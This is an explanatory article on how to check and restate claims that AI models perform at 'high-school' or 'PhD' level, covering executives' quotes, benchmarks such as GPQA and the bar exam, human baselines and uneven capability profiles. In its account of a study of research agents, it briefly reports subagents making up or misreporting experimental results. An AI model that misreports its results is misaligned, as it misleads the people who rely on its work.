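# Claims that AI is at high-school or PhD level: how to check, compare and restate them

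## The claims and the terms needed to examine them

Educational-level labels describe an AI system by a stage of schooling, as when a company calls its chatbot "PhD-level" or a user says that it works like a high-school student. Executives, journalists and critics apply such labels to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the labels often conflict. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rated the company's 2020 model GPT-3 as "maybe toddler-level intelligence", as quoted by Digital Trends. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that GPT-3 "sort of felt to me like talking to a high school student", as the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reported. Toddlers and high-school students are about a dozen years apart in age, so at least one of these descriptions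 of the same model must be wrong as worded.

### The school ladder, 2024 and 2025

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, matched successive GPT models to school levels in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Situational Awareness. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly software that could do most of the mental work people do.) He put GPT-2, from 2019, at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 at that of an elementary schooler and GPT-4, from 2023, at that of a smart high schooler. For the two lower levels he relied on impressions, asking what had impressed people about each model when it came out and at what age a child would have impressed them in the same way. GPT-2 produced a semi-coherent story about unicorns, which somebody had picked from its better attempts, and it could barely count to five. For GPT-4 he used exam scores instead. It beat the vast majority of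 high schoolers on the SAT, the American college admission test, and on Advanced Placement exams.

Aschenbrenner called the comparison "difficult and flawed" and GPT-4 "somewhat uneven", but he still based a forecast on the comparison. He argued that if models went from preschooler to high-schooler level in four years, another jump of that size by 2027 could well produce models as smart as PhDs. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists the high-schooler rating as the first "leap of faith" in his argument because it is the baseline for the rest.

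Murati gave her version the same month, to an audience of about 200 at Dartmouth's engineering school. After systems at the level of a toddler and then a smart high schooler, she expected PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" within a couple of years. When pressed for a date, she said "A year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), the school's own account, keeps the limit to specific tasks. Others were less careful. Digital Trends presented the remark as a description of GPT-5, though the words it quoted don't mention GPT-5. It also reproduced a post on X that said the next generation "will be PhD-level", without limiting the claim to specific tasks. A columnist for the student newspaper, The Dartmouth (2024), wished the moderator had asked what reaching PhD-level intelligence even means.

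The phrase "PhD level" spread before anyone settled what it meant. In September 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) said that AI as a whole had gone from high schooler to college graduate to "mediocre Ph.D. student". In March 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly prepares to launch AI agents* relayed a report by the news site The Information, based on what OpenAI had told investors. It said the company planned to sell agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) at $2,000 a month for knowledge work, $10,000 for software development and $20,000 for "Ph.D.-level" research. This second-hand account of a plan tied no model or test to the top tier. EdexLive, an education news site, noted objections that the label was a marketing gimmick and that top PhD students often outperform the technology while earning far less than $20,000 a month.

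Elon Musk unveiled Grok 4, the new model from his company xAI, on 9 July 2025 and said that, "with respect to academic questions", it was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025) printed this passage along with the concession that followed, that the model might at times lack common sense and had not yet invented new technologies or discovered new physics. R&D World gives the same wording for the claim. A month later the BBC quoted Musk as saying "better than PhD level in everything", without the limit to academic questions. Musk based his claim partly on exam performance. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports that he said Grok 4 could get perfect SAT scores and near-perfect GRE results in every subject. The GRE is a graduate school admission test that people take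 before they start a PhD, so a high score is weak evidence of performing at the level of someone who has finished one.

Altman made his claims for GPT-5 on two successive days in August 2025, and the second was slightly stronger. At a press briefing on Wednesday 6 August, he said the model "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Goldman 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). At the public launch the next day, he said it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" (Associated Press 2025, *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update*). The BBC's headline dropped the comparison and described the model as lifting ChatGPT to "PhD level". Marc Cieslak, a BBC correspondent who had used GPT-5 before its release, found the experience much like using the older chatbot, an evolution rather than a revolution. Carissa Véliz, of the Institute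 for Ethics in AI, thought the launch might be "mostly marketing", and Demis Hassabis, who heads the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, has since rejected the PhD label.

Side by side, the three ladders look like this:

| Model | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Murati, June 2024 | Altman, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | preschooler | no rating | no rating |
| GPT-3 (2020) | elementary schooler | toddler | high-school student |
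| GPT-4 (2023) | smart high schooler | smart high schooler | college student |
| Next step | could be as smart as PhDs by 2027 | PhD intelligence for specific tasks, in about 18 months | GPT-5: PhD-level expert in any topic |

Murati rates GPT-3 lower than Aschenbrenner rates GPT-2, the weaker model before it. They agree only on GPT-4, and because they had worked at the same company and spoke in the same month, their ratings of it probably should not count as independent.

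### Larger words in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him as saying that it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" in the briefing, and Android Authority reported that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI. Brockman's claim is therefore one executive's opinion about a term he considers vague. It has the same form as Altman's remark about GPT-5, and both use the verb "feel".

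OpenAI does have a definition of AGI, but reports of it vary. Goldman quotes the company's mission statement, which defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Forlini, writing for the same magazine a year later, says that OpenAI once defined it as a system able to do "all" such work at least as well as humans. A system that failed at a tenth of paid work could meet the first definition but not the second. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a different objection, raised by outside evaluators in October, that Astra's record scores relied on heavy optimisation of the prompts, the instructions that testers give to a model. OpenAI also claimed that September to have reached an "automated research intern", a label taken from a job instead of a school.

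The use of "superintelligence" has moved further from the word's meaning. It ordinarily means AI that substantially exceeds human intellectual abilities across a broad range of activities, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*. In The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*, AI professor David Krueger adds that such a system would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to control. President Donald Trump was already using "Super Intelligence" for AI in general when Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) explained the relabelling on 23 September. Six days later he signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order's stated reason is that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential,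 and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, as quoted in Goel's *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'*.

According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order requires federal agencies to use the new term in their letters, websites and reports. For now, the term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in the existing statute, so a program that counted as AI on 28 September counted as super intelligence two days later, with no change in what it could do. The order also gave a presidential assistant 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can adopt.

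It does not bind private companies, but some executives followed it anyway. Tom's Guide, citing CNBC, reports that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg switched to "super intelligence" on their third-quarter earnings calls, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept to "AI". On 28 November Trump wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would "soon be making that term mandatory", in a post quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). Anyone who reads "super intelligence" in an American document from this period first has to check whether the writer is claiming an ability or following a style rule.

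### Six terms

A *model version* is one fixed, dated set of trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. A product name can refer to different versions at different times. OpenAI put GPT-5 into ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, so complaints about "ChatGPT" from that July and that September may concern different models.

An *access tier* is the free, paid, business or restricted plan that determines which models a person can use, and how much. When Musk presented Grok 4, xAI offered a stronger variant, Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on a problem, in a plan costing $300 a month. Engadget reported that Grok 4 scored around 40 percent and Heavy over 50 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. A product can also select the model for each request automatically, which is called routing, so even a paying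 user may not know which model answered.

*Reasoning effort* is the setting for how much text a model may generate to work through a problem before it answers. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that Grok 4 ranked behind OpenAI's o4-mini "set to high" on a coding test called SciCode. The order may well be different with o4-mini on a lower setting, so a restatement of the result should include the setting.

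The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. It can matter more than the choice of model. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar situations, Forlini reports that Astra scored 99.9% with an enhanced harness and 66% with the standard one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports 62.7% for the standard harness. A headline that gives only one score for Astra omits this difference of more than 30 points.

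A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. One example is GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner reported that Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, scored about 60%, and he expected models to master the benchmark within a generation or two. By March 2025 EdexLive had reported a score of 87.7% for OpenAI's o3 on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions.

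Such a score means little without a *human baseline*, the score of a described group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Aschenbrenner cites two for GPQA. PhDs answering questions in their own field got about 80%, while PhDs from other sciences barely beat random guessing, even with Google and more than half an hour. Claude 3 Opus scored well above the second group and well below the first. Baselines also differ in what they measure. The one for ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently people use their moves. In a statement on OpenAI's launch page for Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that the model beat this baseline on 96% of the levels.

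### The order of work

The checks depend on one another, so their order matters. The toddler and high-school student labels can serve as a test of that order. The first check is what a label means, because tracing the settings behind it is of little use if the label doesn't specify an ability. Murati spoke of intelligence, while Altman described what a conversation felt like. A model can be fluent and still reason badly, so the two may have been rating different things.

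The next step is to identify the comparison group. Neither executive specified which toddlers or students they meant, or a task on which to compare them with the model. The step after that is to identify the system observed. Both said GPT-3, but the name could refer to more than one model. Aschenbrenner distinguishes the GPT-3 of 2020 from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released less than a year before GPT-4 and which did far better on exams. Readers can tell only after these checks whether the disagreement comes from the property rated, the version remembered or loose wording.

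The last step is to restate the claim so that a test could show it false, by naming the system, the conditions, the tasks, the comparison and a threshold. For GPT-3 it might read: "The 2020 version, without tools and with one attempt per question, gets at least as many of these 100 two-digit additions right as the average pupil in a given class of ten-year-olds working on paper." This claim is much narrower than either executive's, and a teacher with access to the model could check it in an afternoon.

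## Deciding what an educational level is supposed to mean

Someone with a PhD has passed exams, read current research and done some of their own. They can also do many easier things that examiners don't check. People who call a model "PhD-level" could mean that it can do any of these things. Each needs its own test, because a model can do one without being able to do the others.

| What "PhD-level" could mean | A test for it |
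|---|---|
| Answers exam questions in a field | Unseen questions from that field, with scores from PhDs for comparison |
| Can discuss a new research paper | An oral exam on papers that came out after the model's training |
| Carries out original research | An open research question, with experts on that question grading the result |
| Performs at that level across the board | A search for tasks that PhDs find trivial and the model fails |

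### Exam questions and new papers

Exam questions are the easiest of these to test, and models do best on them. GPQA, the set of PhD-level science questions, was the usual evidence in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.

Even within one subject, a good exam score is weaker evidence of a model's other skills than of a person's. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested thirteen models on undergraduate statics, the part of engineering that deals with forces in structures at rest. All thirteen correctly calculated the force in one bar of a truss, but only seven could identify every bar that carries no force, which a student does by looking at the joints. The best solvers also weren't necessarily the best at finding errors in student work. Universities pay PhD students to mark homework on the assumption that people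 who can solve a problem can also mark it, but that assumption isn't safe for these models.

Computer scientist Lance Fortnow proposed a different test in Computational Complexity's *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), defining the term as "the ability to understand a (well-presented) research paper or talk in the field". He expects this of a good PhD student, rather than knowledge of facts, which anyone can look up. Many PhD programmes already test this ability with an oral exam, in which candidates answer questions about a list of papers they receive beforehand.

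Fortnow tried this on GPT-5 with two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. One paper shows that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it isn't, so a candidate has to work out in what sense each is right. He used GPT-5 Thinking for all but the last question, about new research directions, for which he used GPT-5 Pro. The answers were a little more technical than he would have liked, but he thought the model would likely have passed. He added that a good student might work harder to understand the paper intuitively.

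This was a small trial, with one examiner, two papers and no student answering the same questions. One reader commented that the newer paper cites the older one, which probably made the apparent contradiction easier to resolve. Another objected, more seriously, that oral exams work on people because people can't remember much that they don't understand, which may not be true of a model. An examiner could partly get around this by asking about cases the paper doesn't cover.

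### Original research

Fortnow didn't think that passing his exam made GPT-5 a substitute for a PhD student. A PhD requires significant original research, and he hadn't managed to get any language model to make real progress on open questions. Claus Wilke, quoted on the data visualisation site FlowingData, objects to the label on similar grounds. He grants that models have the tenacity for a PhD, as long as somebody pays for the computing. But PhD research involves facts that few people have encountered or written about, and he thinks models can't deal with such facts or keep an accurate mental model of a research topic up to date.

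In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this. They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but hadn't yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input no longer resembles its training data. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 at extra-high reasoning effort and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra credits for experiments. They had access to the web, but the answers weren't on it. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

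The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the finished papers. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The graders found the agents' starting ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had given up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and then built papers around negative results. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the drafts weren't good enough, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, and it went much the same way.

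Two papers from one field are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. The agents had to hand in a paper even if they found nothing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The original authors had also worked on their questions for months, so a PhD student with six days might well have failed too. I give that last objection less weight than the others because both main runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, and the graders criticized the choice of experiments, not the number.

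Newer models have come out since, and OpenAI states that Astra has helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics. "AI can't do research" is therefore too broad a claim for late 2026. The study supports the narrower claim that in mid-2026, agents could do the engineering for this kind of AI research but not the research itself.

### Twenty steps at 95%

Part of the gap between exams and research may come from errors accumulating over many steps. Suppose a project has 20 steps, a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To succeed on 95% of such projects, the model would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

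The 36% is too low if the model can correct itself. A model that repairs half of its errors effectively succeeds on 97.5% of steps, which raises its chance of finishing to about 60%. The 36% is also too low if errors come in clusters. A model might misunderstand 5% of projects from the start and get every step of those wrong, but make no errors in the rest. It would still be right on 95% of steps, but it would finish 95% of projects. The 36% can also be too high, if the model gets worse as the work goes on. Kirgis and colleagues saw signs of this, as their agents increasingly failed to follow instructions over the course of a run.

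Their agents corrected some kinds of error much better than others. Five times, a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) made up or misreported results, and the main agent caught it every time. But neither main agent ever abandoned a failing approach and started again, although the harness allowed it. A calculation from the error rate per step would not have shown this, because most of the harm came from one early decision. Studies of time horizons avoid this problem by measuring success on long tasks directly.

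### Across the board

Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, set the strictest standard. Tangermann's *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious* reports that in September 2025 he called talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense. He said models had some PhD-level capabilities but weren't capable in general, and could still make simple mistakes in high-school maths and counting if someone posed the question in a certain way. In February 2026 he said that systems that could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad still sometimes got elementary maths wrong, according to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. Firstpost quotes a version of his standard that could serve as a test, that an average person shouldn't easily find a trivial flaw.

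Hassabis combines two demands here, consistency and breadth. According to Das, in *Modern systems good but inconsistent*, he was asked whether people aren't uneven too and answered that experts don't make mistakes on trivial problems, which is about consistency within a field. He then added that general models play chess at almost amateur level. That is about breadth, and it's a poor objection to the PhD label because most people with PhDs are amateurs at chess too. Altman did invite the demand for breadth by saying "any topic", but no human expert could meet it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a related argument by Chen and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026, that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models already provide.

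Hassabis's examples of simple errors only partly apply to models from late 2026. On SimpleBench, a text benchmark of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, Claude Fable scored 81.9% and a group of nine people scored 83.7%. With so few people, that difference means little. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets one grade-school maths question wrong, but the question is something of a trick question and people get it wrong too.

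The newest evidence comes from Hassabis's laboratory. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. The best models rarely fail an easy question on a single attempt, but Hassabis's complaint about consistency still applies.

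His complaint about counting also holds, at least for pictures. Visual questions, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in that exam. The gap between people and models is far larger in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks like counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.

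Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but only 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, the company Scale's test of everyday scenes, on which people scored 93.1%. One of the questions is whether a car will fit through the gap between parked cars. According to the Russian-language report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), Astra was the best of 25 models, and 94% of the errors analysed came from missing something in the picture, against 5% from faulty logic. The mathematics score is OpenAI's own, and the two tests may have used different settings, but settings alone probably don't explain such a wide gap. Someone who tested Astra only on written problems could honestly report a very different level from someone who tested it on photographs.

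Models have weak spots besides pictures. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that the later GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is a reviewer's impression, not a measurement, but it concerns a skill that an employer would expect of any graduate.

### Why school stages are not a scale for AI

People go through school in stages, and someone with an advanced skill usually has the easier ones too. Almost nobody starts a PhD in physics before learning to count objects in a picture, so the degree is good evidence that its holder can do this, even though no examiner tested it. People make the same inference about AI models, but a model's success at a harder task is not good evidence that it has the easier skill.

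People make a similar mistake with grade-equivalent scores, which express a test result as a school year and month. A score of 3.7 means the performance expected of a third-grader in the seventh month of the school year. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains that testing companies give one test to several neighbouring grades, plot the scores and fit a trend line. Suppose that on a fifth-grade test the average fourth-grader gets 26 questions right, the average fifth-grader 30 and the average sixth-grader 34. The line rises by four questions a year and, if extended, reaches 46 at ninth grade. A fifth-grader who gets 46 questions right therefore receives a ninth-grade score. She is very good at fifth-grade work, but she may never have seen the algebra that ninth-graders do.

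Central Rivers AEA (2023), an education agency in Iowa, warns about the same error using the example of a fourth-grader who scores 6.3. The score can't show that the child is ready for sixth grade, because the test contains no sixth-grade content. *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents*, from the test publisher Pearson, advises against using such scores for diagnosis or placement. With an AI model, people often make the opposite mistake and assume from its score that it has easier skills that nobody tested.

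Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a model's profile is. (This is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, not OpenAI's chief executive.) For each task they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

z = (model score − human average) / human standard deviation

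They also cap very high and very low values, for instance at 3 and −3, so that one superhuman result can't outweigh the rest. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so z is 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so z is −1.02. This puts the model in roughly the top 3% of people on the mathematics competition and the bottom 16% on the puzzles.

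Gemini 2.5 Pro was far better than most people at one task and clearly worse at the other, but its two values average 0.49, which would also fit a system somewhat better than most people at both. An educational level has the same defect, because it also reduces the profile to one value. Morris and colleagues therefore add a second number, the standard deviation of the z-scores, which is 0 for a perfectly even profile. It was 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had caught up on the visual puzzles. Two tasks are too few to rate a model, and the calculation is only meant as an illustration. People are uneven too, so the method compares a model with the typical human pattern rather than with perfect evenness.

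A toy experiment shows how a model can be better at hard problems than at easy ones. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards, but it failed on a board one move from the solution and on a board that was already solved. Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had almost no easy examples to learn from. Commercial models learn from far more varied data, so the experiment shows one way such a gap can arise, but not how common it is in ChatGPT.

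Ordered levels have the same problem when they don't come from schools. Before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI reportedly had an internal scale of five levels: conversation, reasoning at the level of an unassisted person with a doctorate, agents, innovation, and doing the work of a whole organisation. These look more like different uses of AI than steps on one scale, because they probably don't have to come in that order. Many people who couldn't reason at doctoral level work for days without supervision, and plenty of grocery stores and taxi companies run without employing anyone with a PhD. A system might also learn to innovate before it can work alone for days.

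Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale could measure general intelligence, which they take to be the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Any overall score depends on how much weight each goal and environment gets, and equally plausible weightings give different results. A high score on one type of test therefore doesn't show that a system is broadly capable, and an absurd mistake doesn't by itself show that it lacks outstanding intelligence. So Hassabis's examples are good evidence against "PhD-level in everything" but much weaker evidence against "highly intelligent".

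### What the label is good for

The best argument for educational labels is that laypeople understand them. A newcomer who reads "from preschooler to smart high schooler in four years" learns that models improved a great deal between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which they might not learn from a list of benchmark scores. A rough summary can give the right direction of change even when it hides the details. In the Gemini example, the average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38 between the two models, and the newer model was better at both tasks.

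A broad label can also include a warning. In April 2025 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, suggested "Jagged AGI" for models that are superhuman in some areas but so unreliable in others that people need expertise to tell which is which (quoted in Willison 2025). FlowingData, commenting on Wilke, said that most people want a diligent intern who answers at once, not a PhD-level assistant. An intern may be the better comparison for everyday work, since people expect to check what an intern hands in.

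The label "PhD-level" alone is little help in deciding whether to give a model a particular task. Adding a limit takes only a few words, such as Murati's "for specific tasks". If Altman had kept that limit, his claim would have been close to what Hassabis accepts, that models have some PhD-level capabilities.

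## Checking which people the model was compared with

A claim that a model beats PhDs, lawyers or students compares the model's score with that of a particular group of people. Evaluators choose whom to include, what questions and time limit to give them, and how to summarise the results. Different choices can make the same model look average instead of outstanding, as happened with GPT-4's result on the American bar exam. These choices matter less today for the GPQA science questions, but only because models now score so much higher than people on them.

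### Who answered the GPQA questions

Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. It has 448 questions, each with four possible answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports that experts in each field wrote the questions and that the human scores come from two other groups, experts in the same field and skilled people from outside it. The people from outside the field could use the web freely and took over 30 minutes on average.

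The outsiders got 34% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The experts got 65%, or 74% excluding the items on which they later recognised a mistake. The experts either had a PhD in the field or were still working on one, so even this baseline doesn't consist purely of people with PhDs. The experts' low score isn't so surprising, since a PhD in chemistry covers a small part of chemistry.

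Most published scores come from the Diamond subset, which has 198 questions. Rein and colleagues kept a question for Diamond if both expert validators got it right and most of the non-experts got it wrong. This is a sensible way to remove faulty and easy questions, but it makes the validators' own answers an unfair baseline for the subset, because Rein and colleagues used those answers to choose the questions.

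Suppose there are 100 equally hard questions, and any expert has a 65% chance of getting each one right. Two experts will both be right on about 42 of them (0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42). They have a perfect score on those 42 only because the selection dropped every question that either of them missed. A third expert will still get about 65% of the 42 right. Real questions vary in how hard and how clear they are, so the selection also favours questions that experts find easier, and a new expert would probably score between 65% and 100%. Selection also lowers the outsiders' score on Diamond, which has to be below 50% however much they know. A fresh group of outsiders would probably do better.

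The two sets are easy to confuse. In *All evaluations*, the testing company Artificial Analysis describes Diamond but gives the human scores for all 448 questions, 65% and 34%. The 80% that Aschenbrenner cited for PhDs is higher than either expert figure for the full set and may refer to Diamond. Anyone who compares a model with "PhDs on GPQA" should therefore say which questions the PhDs answered.

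### OpenAI's own PhDs

A sound baseline for Diamond needs people who had no part in selecting its questions. OpenAI recruited such people for the launch of its o1 model in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that experts with PhDs answered the Diamond questions and that o1 was the first model to beat them. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, which reposts a news report, gives the scores as just under 70% for the experts and 78% for o1.

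This was a better comparison than reusing the validators' scores, but the text of OpenAI's announcement omits the number of experts, their time limit, their tools and their pay. It also doesn't specify whether the chemists answered only chemistry questions. A physicist who has to answer biology questions is in nearly the same position as the outsiders in the original study, so assigning experts questions outside their fields would have lowered the human score.

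The average also hides large differences between subjects. On single attempts, o1 got 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Much of its lead over the experts' overall score came from physics, and its chemistry score was below that overall score. The announcement gives no human scores by subject, so we can't tell from it whether o1 beat the chemists at chemistry.

A fair comparison also gives the model and the people the same number of attempts. The 78% matches o1's score when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts; with one attempt, o1 scored 77.3%. The difference is small here, but it is much larger for another claim in the same announcement. On the AIME mathematics competition, o1 averaged 11.1 out of 15 with one attempt per problem and 13.9 when a scoring program chose from 1,000 attempts. OpenAI used the 13.9 to place o1 among the top 500 students in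 the country, although students submit only one set of answers.

OpenAI handled this better when it tested a version of o1 on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. The model had the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the contestants, and it ranked in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, its score rose from 213 points to 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. Only the first result compares the model with the contestants under the same limits.

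### What a score of 96% adds

Newer models score so high on GPQA itself that most of these doubts about the o1 comparison no longer matter there. GPT-4 got 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out. GPT-6 Astra got 96.3% in a run by Artificial Analysis. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a page that collects scores, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 96.4% in a run on 17 October 2026, which it credits to Epoch AI, a research group that also checks developers' own GPQA scores against its results. OpenAI's experts would have needed over 26 more points to match either model, and it's hard to believe that better pay or another hour would have raised their scores that much.

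The benchmark can no longer separate the best models. A score of 96.3% means about seven wrong answers out of 198. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had new experts review the Diamond questions and marked seven as unreliable because those experts disagreed with the question writers. These may not be the same seven that the models miss, but a model that gets one more question "right" at this level may only be matching a faulty answer key. Epoch AI called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May 2026, and Vals AI, another testing company, has archived it. By late October, Artificial Analysis listed it under "Legacy Evaluations" in *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

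So it is fair to say that the best models now answer difficult multiple-choice science questions better than the PhDs who have tried them. However, the questions are public, so later models may have been trained on them. A larger reservation is that choosing between four answers tests only the exam-question reading of "PhD-level", because someone else has already found the question, made sure that it has an answer and listed that answer with three wrong ones. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that o1's result didn't mean the model was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

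Epoch AI makes a similar point about older reasoning benchmarks in general, which are text-only and easy to grade, with tasks that take experts a few hours at most. To try a different kind of task, its staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models in which step of the manual each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%. Epoch AI says it has no strong human baseline for this task, only light experiments that suggest people can do it in well under half an hour, so readers can see how weak the comparison is.

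### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. The claim is too old to describe today's models, but it is still the best worked example of how a percentile depends on the comparison group. *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4’s bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) initially accepted GPT-4's score and examined only which test takers it was compared with.

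The Uniform Bar Exam has 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays and other written tasks. GPT-4 got 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298. Most states that use the exam pass people at 270. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report cited no source that contained any. The closest Martínez came to finding a source was a footnote in a draft paper by Katz and colleagues, who had run the simulated exam. The footnote mentioned a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration".

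Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, very similar exam. In the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile, which fits OpenAI's claim. But most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeaters and 284 first-timers. The median score in the February chart was about 264, compared with 282 in July. GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile on the latest July chart that Martínez could find.

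July has its repeaters too, about 23% of test takers nationally, so Martínez next estimated how GPT-4 would do against first-timers only. No chart exists for them. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), took the mean of 287.6 from official data and worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's distance from the mean is then

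z = (298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30

and about 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point.

Martínez then removed everyone who had failed, because a comparison with lawyers should leave out people who can't become lawyers. He estimates that 31% of first-timers fail by scoring below 270 and that 62% score below GPT-4. So 62 − 31 = 31% of first-timers pass but score below GPT-4, which is about 45% of the 69% who pass. The paper's table and results section also give the 45th percentile, but its abstract gives the 48th.

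| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-timers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

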